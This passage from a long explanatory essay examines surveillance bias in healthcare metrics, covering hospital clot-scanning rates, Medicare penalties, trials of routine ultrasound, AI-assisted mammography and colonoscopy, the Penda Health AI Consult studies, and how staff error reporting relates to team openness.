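The ratio is smaller in the clinical data than in the insurance claims. Better adjustment for patients' health may have removed part of the difference, which would mean that surveillance bias explained less of the original gap than it seemed to. But the 208 hospitals had joined a programme to improve surgery, so they may already have been more alike. Although clinical data can correct wrong billing codes, they still omit clots that nobody scanned for.

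### Sicker patients and reverse causation

A hospital that scans more might also have more clots to find. Its patients may be older or sicker, a difference in what researchers call case mix. The clots may also cause the scanning (reverse causation), because a swollen leg prompts a scan and a ward that has recently had several clots may start scanning more readily. In both cases, at least some of the extra recorded clots would reflect a real difference in how many patients developed one.

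The share of scans that find a clot is a rough test of why some hospitals scan more. If they scanned more only because more of their patients had symptoms, a scan should find a clot about equally often everywhere. In the figures from Bilimoria and colleagues, the hospitals that scanned least found about one clot for every 6 scans, and those that scanned most found one for every 12. This suggests that the hospitals that scanned most were also scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot, as surveillance bias would require.

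This test depends on the scan rate in the lowest quarter of hospitals, which is disputed. *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation practices* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2014) covered the same operations and years at 2,820 hospitals, and several of the researchers worked on both studies. It reported 85 scans per 1,000 patients in the lowest quarter, not 32, though its figure for the highest quarter was almost the same as the other study's. At 85 scans per 1,000 patients, the lowest quarter would have found one clot for every 17 scans, and the argument would no longer work.

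Chung and colleagues mainly studied why some hospitals scan so much. They found that teaching status, the number of trainee doctors per bed, the legal climate for malpractice claims and the local market all contributed, and concluded that the main reasons were non-clinical. If a hospital scans more because its doctors fear lawsuits, reverse causation is a less likely explanation for its high clot rate. Teaching status is more ambiguous, because trainees may order more tests, but teaching hospitals also tend to get more difficult cases.

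The main evidence that part of the difference is real comes from hospitals for US military veterans. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (Holcomb, DeRussy and colleagues, 2015) covers 25,975 surgical patients at 79 of these hospitals between 2005 and 2009. Staff recorded clots in 296 patients during the hospital stay and in another 114 after discharge but within 30 days of surgery.

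Hospitals that scanned more during the stay recorded more clots during the stay (correlation 0.33), which surveillance bias alone could explain. Staff normally treat the clots they find, so hospitals that found more of them should, if anything, have had fewer clots after patients went home. Holcomb and colleagues found almost no correlation between scanning during the stay and clots after discharge (0.03), and hospitals with more clots during the stay also tended to have more afterwards. This suggests that these hospitals' patients really were more prone to clots, or that their care was worse, and that some of the extra scanning was a response to the higher number of clots.

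There are too few data to show whether more scanning benefits patients. The 114 later clots average fewer than two per hospital, so chance largely determined each hospital's rate after discharge. With 79 hospitals, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.19 to 0.25, so scanning could still have a modest benefit. The link between clots during the stay and clots afterwards was only just statistically significant. It could also arise because some hospitals are more alert to clots than others, both before and after discharge. However, hospitals that scanned more during the stay did not scan significantly more afterwards.

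Scanning probably creates much of the difference between hospitals, and real differences in clotting create some of it. None of these studies can show how much each contributes. A fixed-detector comparison could do so by giving a random sample of surgical patients at every hospital the same scan on the same day after the operation. Differences in the results would then reflect the patients and their care rather than each hospital's usual scanning habits. A randomised trial of ultrasound screening instead tests whether extra scanning helps patients.

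### Penalties for recorded harm

Surveillance bias matters more when a hospital's payments depend on how many complications it records. Since fiscal year 2015, Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. The score combines rates of several infections with a composite of other complications, including clots after surgery. Because the penalty always applies to the worst quarter, about the same number of hospitals would be penalized even if all of them became safer. A hospital that starts looking harder for clots while others do not will move closer to a penalty.

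Rajaram, Chung and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, examined the first year of penalties, when Medicare penalised 721 of 3,284 hospitals. They scored each hospital from 0 to 8 for its volume of patients, accreditations and advanced services. Medicare penalised 37 of the 55 hospitals with the highest score (67.3%) and 53 of the 422 with the lowest (12.6%).

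Accreditations and advanced services don't prove that a hospital is safe, so Rajaram and colleagues looked at ten other published measures, covering surgery, heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals with higher scores did better on nine of them. It would be surprising if these hospitals were so much worse at avoiding complications.

Surveillance bias in the clot rate can't be the whole explanation, because clots are only one part of the programme's score. Infection rates may have a similar bias, since a hospital that sends more samples to the laboratory will find more infections. Case mix probably matters too. Medicare penalised 32.8% of hospitals in the quartile with the most complex patients and 12.1% in the quartile with the least complex. The results are good evidence that the penalties were poorly targeted, but they don't show how much of the problem came from differences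 in testing.

To test whether the penalties led hospitals to prevent more harm, Roshun Sankaran of the University of Michigan and colleagues compared hospitals that narrowly received a penalty with hospitals that narrowly escaped one. Across 15.4 million Medicare patients at 3,238 hospitals, a penalty led to no significant change in the targeted conditions, in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days (Mathias, 2019, *CMS penalty program not linked to hospital safety improvements*).

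Across all hospitals in the study, those with a penalty had 2.72 targeted conditions per 1,000 patients and the others had 2.06, while about 9% of patients died within 30 days in both groups. The similar death rates don't show whether the extra conditions were real or whether the penalised hospitals were just as safe, because the difference in recorded conditions was only 0.66 per 1,000. Even if every extra condition had been fatal, deaths would have risen from 90 to 90.7 per 1,000, which still rounds to 9%.

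*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared the change in infections after two kinds of operation that the programme targets, colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, with the change after operations outside the programme. It found no significant effect of the programme. The data end in September 2015, at the end of the first year of penalties, so they can't rule out a slower response.

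Both studies rely partly on recorded conditions, so their results are ambiguous in the same way as any other count. The count did not fall, as it should have if hospitals had responded by preventing more harm or by looking less hard for it. It could have stayed level if hospitals prevented more harm and also got better at finding the rest, but nothing in either study suggests this happened.

### Changes to the programme and the measure

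CMS revised the scoring in 2018 and 2019. It limited the influence of extreme results, updated the adjustment for patients' risk and gave each component equal weight. Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, examined the penalties for fiscal year 2020 to see whether these changes had helped.

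The gap related to complex patients had mostly closed. Medicare penalised about 26% of hospitals in the quarter with the most complex patients and 22% in the quarter with the least complex, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The gap related to teaching remained large:

| Share of hospitals penalised | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Most intensive teaching | 62.2% | 55.8% |

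Serpa and colleagues also found that Medicare penalised nearly half of top-level trauma centres, compared with 23% of other hospitals. One would expect this pattern if the new scoring had accounted for some of the differences between patients but not for differences in testing, which none of the revisions addressed. It is not proof, because teaching hospitals and trauma centres may have patients at high risk for reasons that the usual measure of complexity misses. Hospitals that serve many poor patients were also more likely to be penalised, and there is no obvious reason to think that they all test more.

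Chance seems to affect the penalties as well. Of 761 hospitals that Medicare penalised in 2020 and that had results for the next year, 268 were not penalised again in 2021. Safety is unlikely to have improved that quickly at a third of the 761.

The programme is still running. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from July, announced no changes to it for the coming year. The score still includes the composite that contains the clot rate, and HFMA estimates the number of penalised hospitals at 721 out of 2,891, coincidentally the same number as in the first year.

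CMS has, however, adopted a new clot measure for a separate programme, which pays hospitals for reporting data and doesn't penalise them for a high rate. Reporting the measure is voluntary from 2028 and mandatory from 2030. It uses electronic health records for all adult surgical patients, not just those on Medicare, and CMS says it may eventually replace the old clot rate. CMS is also dropping two measures of whether hospitals gave preventive treatment, because it considers the new measure more closely tied to patient outcomes.

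The new measure counts a clot only if the records show an imaging test followed by blood-thinning treatment within 24 hours. The treatment requirement should exclude some false alarms and some clots that doctors considered too minor to treat. But a clot that nobody scans for still doesn't count, and the adjustment for patients' risk doesn't include how often the hospital scans. Surveillance bias could therefore affect the new measure much as it affected the old one.

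The new measure also adds a way to miss clots, because the scan and the treatment must be in the same record system as the operation. A patient who goes to another hospital with a clot may therefore not be counted. CMS concedes that hospitals with several record systems may look better for this reason. It expects the effect to be limited, because many clots occur before discharge and about 75% of patients with complications after surgery return to the hospital that operated on them.

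Experts were divided on the measure. *Summary of Technical Expert Panel Evaluation of Measures* (Leflore, Anderson and Jacobs, 2024) reports that 15 of 19 voting members of one panel thought it could distinguish good care from poor care. Members also worried that a surgeon might "game" it by advising a patient with a clot to go to a different hospital. In January 2026, 65% of a second committee voted against recommending the measure, partly because the criteria for diagnosing a clot were unclear, but CMS adopted it. Since the measure already draws on imaging records, CMS could publish each hospital's scanning rate beside its clot rate. Readers could then compare hospitals that scan at similar rates, although this would not separate surveillance bias from real differences.

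## Trials of extra detection

The hospital comparisons could not fully separate the effect of more scanning from real differences in clotting, because hospitals that scan more also have different patients and give different care. A randomised trial removes such differences by letting chance decide which patients get extra checks. The two groups start with about the same number of problems, so a large gap in the number found must come from the checks.

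However, random assignment alone can't show why the number of recorded errors rose. A trial of the checking tool from the earlier example could show that the tool doubled the number of recorded errors, but not whether staff found more of their errors or became careless and made more.

Interpreting a rise in detected errors requires an independent measure of harm, one that the detection tool doesn't record and can affect only by changing how much harm occurs. If detected errors rise and measured harm falls, people found more errors and prevented some harm. If both rise, the tool has probably made things worse. A rise in detected errors with no change in measured harm is the hardest result to interpret. The extra errors may have been harmless, nobody may have acted on them, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit.

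### Routine ultrasound after an injury

*Trauma patients at risk for venous thromboembolism who undergo routine duplex ultrasound* (Kay, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,989 patients at one trauma centre to routine leg scans or to scans only when doctors suspected a clot. All had at least a moderate risk of clots and received the usual preventive treatment. Staff scanned the routine group on days 1, 3 and 7 and then weekly.

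| Found in hospital | Routine scans (995 patients) | No routine scans (994 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clots below the knee | 124 (12.5%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Clots above the knee | 19 (1.9%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Pulmonary emboli | 1 (0.1%) | 9 (0.9%) |

Counting both kinds of leg clot, the group given routine scans had 143 recorded clots and the group given ordinary care had 16, about a ninefold difference. Since the groups should have had similar numbers of actual clots, ordinary care probably found about 11% of those that routine scans could find. That is close to the 14% in the earlier study of weekly scans.

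The trial's registry entry, Intermountain Health Care's *SToP*, lists silent leg clots as the main outcome and emboli only as a secondary one. The scanned group was almost bound to look worse on the main outcome, however much the scans helped. Emboli are a better test because leg scans don't detect them, and the scanned group had fewer emboli despite having far more recorded clots.

But there were only ten emboli. If one of the nine in the unscanned group had occurred in the scanned group instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Al-Sharydah, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023), in *Ultrasound surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and subsequent venous thromboembolism in adults*, calculate that the true reduction in risk could be from 13% to 99%, and they rate the certainty of the result as very low.

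The effect is also suspiciously large for the amount of extra treatment. Doctors gave full doses of blood thinners to 25 patients with leg clots in the scanned group and 6 in the unscanned group. If those 19 extra treatments prevented eight emboli, about 40% of the extra patients would otherwise have had an embolism before leaving hospital. Yet the unscanned group had only nine emboli, from what were presumably about 140 leg clots, mostly undetected. Doctors probably treated the most dangerous clots and may have responded to others in different ways, but the difference in risk is still large.

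Surveillance bias may also have affected the count of emboli. The doctors knew which patients had had routine scans, and a doctor who has just seen clear leg veins, or has already started treatment, has less reason to order a CT scan of the chest. Al-Sharydah and colleagues mention fewer investigations for emboli as one possible effect of screening. If that happened, some emboli in the scanned group went unrecorded. At 90 days, Kay and colleagues found no difference between the groups in clots, emboli or deaths.

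Some observational studies of routine scanning found more clots but no fewer emboli. Shackford, Cipolle and colleagues (2016) compared a trauma centre that scanned patients routinely with one that scanned only those with symptoms. The odds of a clot diagnosis were 5.3 times as high at the centre that scanned routinely, while 0.4% of patients at each centre had an embolism. The centres had 772 and 454 patients, so this was about three emboli against two, far too few to show that scanning made no difference. According to Al-Sharydah and colleagues, 57% of patients received preventive drugs at the centre that scanned routinely and 80% at the other. This difference could have hidden a benefit from the scans.

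Al-Sharydah and colleagues pooled four observational studies. Routinely scanned patients had almost five times the odds of a recorded clot. Their odds of an embolism were 31% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 74% lower to 85% higher. The reduction was clear only when the researchers left out the before-and-after study by Haut and colleagues, which they considered the most prone to bias. In *Asymptomatic Trauma Patients Screened for Venous Thromboembolism Have a Higher Risk Profile*, Johnson, Koganti and colleagues (2020) also found fewer emboli among scanned patients at their own hospital, although those patients had a higher risk to begin with. Johnson and colleagues add that some hospitals discourage routine scans because the extra clots count against them in public scores and payments.

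Strong evidence shows that routine scans find many more clots, but the evidence that they prevent emboli is weak. A larger trial, King Abdullah International Medical Research Center's *Diagnosing Deep-vein Thrombosis Early in Critically Ill Patients*, is testing routine ultrasound in intensive care. Its target is 1,800 patients, and it was still recruiting in mid-2026. Its main outcome is death from any cause within 90 days. If a quarter of such patients die in that time, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall in mortality of about six percentage points or more, and clots may not cause that many deaths.

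### AI-supported mammography

In breast screening, interval cancers are an independent outcome that is more common than death. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, often because a woman notices a lump. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and others are new. If a better detector catches dangerous cancers sooner, there should be fewer interval cancers.

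In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the interval cancer results of MASAI, a Swedish trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The paper covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

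| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated from the rows below) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

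The trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than usual, because the AI also reduced radiologists' work. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

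Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, but it depends partly on how many cancers screening finds. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if this helps nobody. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the other group, about 93, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

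The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, the control group probably had about 65 more undetected cancers than the AI group. Some of those would be found at the next screening, and others might never cause symptoms, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. The next round could show which is more common. If both groups then had the same kind of screening and the AI group had about 65 fewer cancers, the extra cancers in the first round were just found earlier.

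Some results suggest that the extra detections mattered. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of more aggressive types (43 versus 59). These categories overlap, so they are not independent evidence, and the differences were reported only descriptively.

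The trial did not compare deaths, and its two years of follow-up would have been too short to do so. The radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced readers. The radiologist also puts the reduction in reading work at 44%, a large benefit even if AI prevents no interval cancers.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

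Extra detection of thyroid cancer brought little visible benefit in South Korea. The government launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't include the thyroid, but according to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, cheap ultrasound examinations became widespread and diagnoses rose sharply.

*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports 6.3 new cases per 100,000 people in 1999 and 63.4 in 2012, a tenfold rise. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports 46.6 in 2006, 115.0 in 2012 and 63.5 in 2015. The 2012 figures probably differ because the papers use different standard populations to adjust for age, but both series peak that year.

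*Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that the death rate from thyroid cancer stayed at about 0.5 per 100,000 people a year for a decade. By 2012 there were thus roughly 100 extra diagnoses a year for every death from the disease. Even if ultrasound had prevented as many deaths as still occurred, nearly all the extra patients would have gained nothing from their diagnosis. Many had surgery, which can cause complications.

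This was not a trial, so a real increase in cancer could have coincided with better treatment that kept deaths level, but two details make that unlikely. The share of tumours smaller than 1 cm rose from 6% in 1962 to 43% in 2009, according to *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening*. Incidence also fell by almost half in the three years after 2012, faster than one would expect if a slow-growing cancer had really become less common. The end of a backlog and a decline in scanning may each explain part of the fall.

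People with high incomes had more thyroid screening and more recorded thyroid cancer, but people with low incomes were more likely to die of it. For comparison, *Income differences* also looked at lung cancer and stroke, which thyroid scans can't detect. People with high incomes had fewer cases of both and fewer deaths from them. The thyroid pattern is what one would expect if wealthier people had more scans but were not sicker.

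The evidence on deaths isn't entirely consistent. *Decreasing trends* reports that thyroid cancer mortality began to fall in the early 2000s and that cancers with distant spread began to decline in 2010, so early detection may have helped a few people. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality* found that mortality among 434,228 patients was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, and it raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cases. But a death rate among diagnosed patients, unlike deaths per 100,000 residents, would also rise if doctors stopped diagnosing harmless tumours, because the remaining patients would be sicker on average.

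### AI-assisted colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, though most never do. Computer-aided detection systems analyse the video as the doctor works and mark suspected polyps on the screen.

*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis of 44 randomised trials. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it, and the average number found per examination rose from 0.78 to 0.98, a factor of 1.26. Some of the trials measured the share of adenomas detected by examining the same patients twice in a row. The first examination missed 35.3% of the adenomas without the software and 16.1% with it, so the share detected rose from about 65% to 84%, a factor of 1.3. That is about enough to account for the increase in adenomas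 found per examination. The second examination misses some adenomas too, so both detection rates are probably too high.

Doctors therefore found more adenomas because they missed fewer. But the adenoma count depends partly on the software, and the harm that matters is colorectal cancer in later years. Gains are smaller for the growths most likely to become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, a review from September 2026, reports that the share of patients found to have advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. It also cites an analysis of 48 trials in which no system significantly improved the detection of advanced adenomas. Current guidance neither recommends nor opposes routine use because the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients is very uncertain.

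Detection software does not always increase the number of adenomas found. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combines trials with 38,986 patients, found that three of the systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 15% to 26%. But in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, experienced doctors found 0.66 adenomas per examination both with and without the software. With it, they found more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to miss (0.30 per examination, compared with 0.19 without it).

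*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 1,356 people in Taiwan, in hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas. Detection rose significantly only among people who had tested positive for hidden blood in their stool. The extra finds in this group were mainly tiny adenomas, and under US guidelines they put patients on a more intensive follow-up schedule. More examinations will find more small adenomas, so the software could keep adding to the record long after the first visit. A trial that followed patients for years and compared cancers, including those that appear between examinations, would show whether this extra work is worthwhile.

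### The Penda Health studies

In the 2025 study of AI Consult at Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, outside doctors measured the fall in errors without knowing which clinicians had the tool. However, they never saw the patients. They graded written notes, which AI Consult reads and prompts clinicians to change.

Korom and colleagues report that notes were about a quarter longer with the tool at the start of the study (500 characters against 400) and that the gap later widened slightly. Penda also coached clinicians in the tool group to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. Both changes could make care look better than it was. If a clinician asks about a child's fever but doesn't write down the answer, a grader may record an error that never happened. If the tool prompts the clinician to write it down, the grader won't record that error, even though the child's care is the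 same.

Fuller notes could also make care look worse. A grader can't tell that a clinician has overlooked a warning sign if it isn't in the notes. Once the tool has prompted the clinician to record the patient's chest pain, a grader can see that the clinician failed to investigate it. Graders may therefore have detected a larger share of the errors in one group than in the other, but the notes alone aren't enough to determine which.

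Some of the results suggest that notes improved more than care. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, but a question that was asked and not written down is easily mistaken for one that was never asked. Errors in the other categories fell by 10% to 16%. Korom and colleagues also had two AI models grade the notes. By the models' grading, treatment errors fell by 19% to 22%, compared with 13% by the doctors' grading. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians with the tool had already been writing for an AI reader. But a change in wording doesn't explain the drop in wrong prescriptions well, so some of the improvement in treatment was probably real.

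The doctors who graded the visits were also inconsistent. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the graders didn't know who had the tool, random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and chose the graders.

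The study also measured outcomes that didn't depend on notes, but they were weak evidence. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up calls. Patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), so patients' behaviour partly reflected whether they got the medicine they wanted. Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about the others, with one death in each group. A difference of two reports is almost no evidence that the tool was harmful.

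A second trial had a better independent measure of outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Callers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without seeing the tool's advice.

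Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range went from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

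The trial didn't rule out a reduction in treatment failures either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell only by about the same proportion as diagnostic errors did in the first study, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.7%, and a trial of this size would usually miss that difference.

The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. These figures may be similar because all three really improved, or because graders gave fuller notes higher marks for everything. Several narrower measures, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, showed no significant difference, although some involved few patients.

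Clinicians often didn't correct what the tool found, which may be another reason for the weak effect on patients. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. Individual finds can still matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who said she would have missed a child's problem if the tool hadn't checked her work. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis, but one case can't show how often the tool makes a difference.

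Hospital admissions and deaths would be more objective measures than treatment failure, but the trial had only 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that future trials may therefore have to measure the process of care instead. If those measures come from clinicians' notes, the tool will again influence the evidence used to judge it. Researchers could avoid this by recording a sample of visits in both groups and having doctors grade the recordings. They could also send in actors trained to present a known illness, a form of planted error, and check what the clinicians did.

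## Staff error reports in hospitals

In the second Penda trial, callers phoned patients to ask how they had fared. Most hospitals have no similar check on their own errors. Their logs depend largely on what staff choose to report, and people who expect blame may keep quiet. A unit may therefore record many errors because its staff are careless or because they are unusually honest about their mistakes.

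### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies organisations, expected hospital units with good leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. She picked eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals.

Trained medical investigators, who worked independently of her, looked for errors for six months. They read patients' charts and visited each unit every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days across the units.

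Edmondson measured leadership with a questionnaire that she adapted from one for aircraft cockpit crews. She sent it to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 (55%) replied. Units that their own staff rated more highly had more detected errors. Across the eight units, the rate of detected errors correlated with the nurse manager's coaching (0.74), the quality of relationships (0.74) and how well staff thought the unit performed (0.76).

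A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then observed the eight units, interviewed their staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit clearly did not fit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes the two extremes. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

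Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the open units were more willing to report errors. She proposed that a manager's reaction to mistakes creates a climate of openness or fear that reinforces itself. If so, the teams that most need to improve may be the least likely to reveal the errors they could learn from. She and others later called this openness "psychological safety", meaning that people feel they can admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished.

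### What eight units can support

Error rates per patient day do not account for how many drugs patients receive, so the open units might have had more chances to make errors. Edmondson could partly check this, because patients who receive more drugs should also have more harmful reactions that nobody could have prevented. Such reactions showed no relationship with the units' ratings.

The best evidence for her explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from staff reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts, which depend less on anyone's willingness to speak.

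With only eight units, however, all of these figures are very imprecise. The true value could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95 for the correlation of 0.74, and from about −0.5 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.31, so the difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance. The survey also directly measured willingness to report, but the correlation between that measure and the error rate (0.55) wasn't significant either.

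None of this shows that the open units made fewer errors. If they had, one would expect a negative correlation for the errors in the charts, but it was slightly positive. Edmondson wrote that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors" and that separating them is rarely feasible in a working organisation. She speculated that open units might make fewer errors.

Popular retellings often drop that caution. One summary of Edmondson's study, on the website psychsafety.com, states flatly that the better teams had higher rates "not because they made more mistakes". A fire-science network's catalogue entry for Edmondson's paper reverses the result, saying that well-coordinated teams had fewer errors. Sutton, in *Organizational Behavior*, gets the direction right but says the error figures came from questionnaires that nurses filled in. The investigators counted the errors and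 read the charts themselves, which makes the tenfold range harder to explain solely by nurses not reporting errors.

Harvard Magazine adds that open leadership can reduce mistakes in the long run, because people who hear about a colleague's mistake can avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but testing it would require tracking the actual number of errors over time, which Edmondson's study didn't do.

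### Larger studies of nursing units

Larger studies have often found the opposite pattern. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units at ten US hospitals, then counted the medication errors in each unit's incident reports over the next six months. They asked about "safety organizing", meaning habits such as discussing errors and questioning the usual way of doing things. Units that scored one standard deviation higher on these habits had about 11% fewer reported errors, after adjustment for size, staffing and type of unit. But units whose nurses trusted their manager more had about 16% more reported errors per standard deviation of trust, the same direction Edmondson found.

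Vogus and Sutcliffe reject the idea that a high number of error reports is a sign of safety. They argue that units with many reports would then also do well on other measures, but in their data nurse managers rated those units lower for quality of care. This is weak evidence, because managers read the incident reports and may have based their ratings on them. Hofmann and Mark (2006) make a better argument using a random national sample of US hospitals, in which a good safety climate was associated with fewer medication errors and also predicted nurses' back injuries and patients' urinary tract infections. Those outcomes depend less on whether anyone admits a mistake, although the number of recorded infections depends on how often staff test for them.

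*Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (Chang and Mark, 2010) covered 279 units in 146 hospitals. Among units where staff communicated poorly about errors, those with a smaller share of registered nurses reported more errors. More actual errors seems a better explanation than openness alone, since there is no obvious reason why less qualified staff would be more forthcoming.

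Flynn, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Nurses' Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors*, asked 686 nurses in 82 units how often they took four steps to catch errors, such as comparing the medication list with the patient's record at the start of a shift. Units where nurses took these steps more often had fewer reported errors. One extra point on the 16-point scale was associated with an error rate about 13% lower. A supportive working environment had no significant direct link with the error rate, but nurses in supportive units took these steps more often.

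*Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a 2021 systematic review, found six studies of medication errors. Four of them linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Only two of the six used incident data. The others relied mostly on nurses' own impressions, and a nurse who thinks well of a unit may also remember fewer of its mistakes.

| Study | Units | What the researchers counted | Which units had more |
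|---|---|---|---|
| Edmondson | 8 | Errors from charts, visits and staff reports | Units with higher ratings for leadership |
| Vogus and Sutcliffe | 78 | Errors in incident reports | Units with weaker safety habits, and units with more trust in the manager |
| Chang and Mark | 279 | Reported errors | Units with both a poor learning climate and fewer registered nurses |
| Flynn and colleagues | 82 | Reported errors that reached the patient | Units where nurses checked less |

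These results may be compatible, because a good unit may make fewer errors and also report a larger share of them. Whether the recorded count rises or falls depends on which change is larger. If errors fall by half, the count rises by 50% when the share reported triples, but falls by 25% when that share grows only by half. A rise is more likely where staff used to report very little, because reporting has more room to grow.

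Vogus and Sutcliffe's figures fit this account. In their model, an extra standard deviation of trust in the manager went with about 38% more reported errors in units with weak safety habits, and about 4% fewer in units with strong ones. Perhaps nurses who trust their manager report what goes wrong, and the units with strong habits had less to report. The study can't confirm this because it had no count of true errors.

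The definition of an error matters as well. Edmondson included errors that hadn't yet harmed anyone, and her better-rated units also intercepted more errors. Flynn and colleagues counted only errors that reached the patient. If a nurse notices a wrong dose and stops it, the error adds to Edmondson's count but not to Flynn's, so a unit that is good at catching errors can look bad by the first count and good by the second.

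Both patterns can appear in the same hospitals. *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* (2021) looked at 468 recorded errors in 28 units. Units whose managers spent more time planning and evaluating the work had more recorded errors, while units whose patients were happier with the results of their care had fewer. The first finding may reflect better recording, and the second may reflect better care. But managers may also plan more because their unit has problems.

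### Reports from English hospitals

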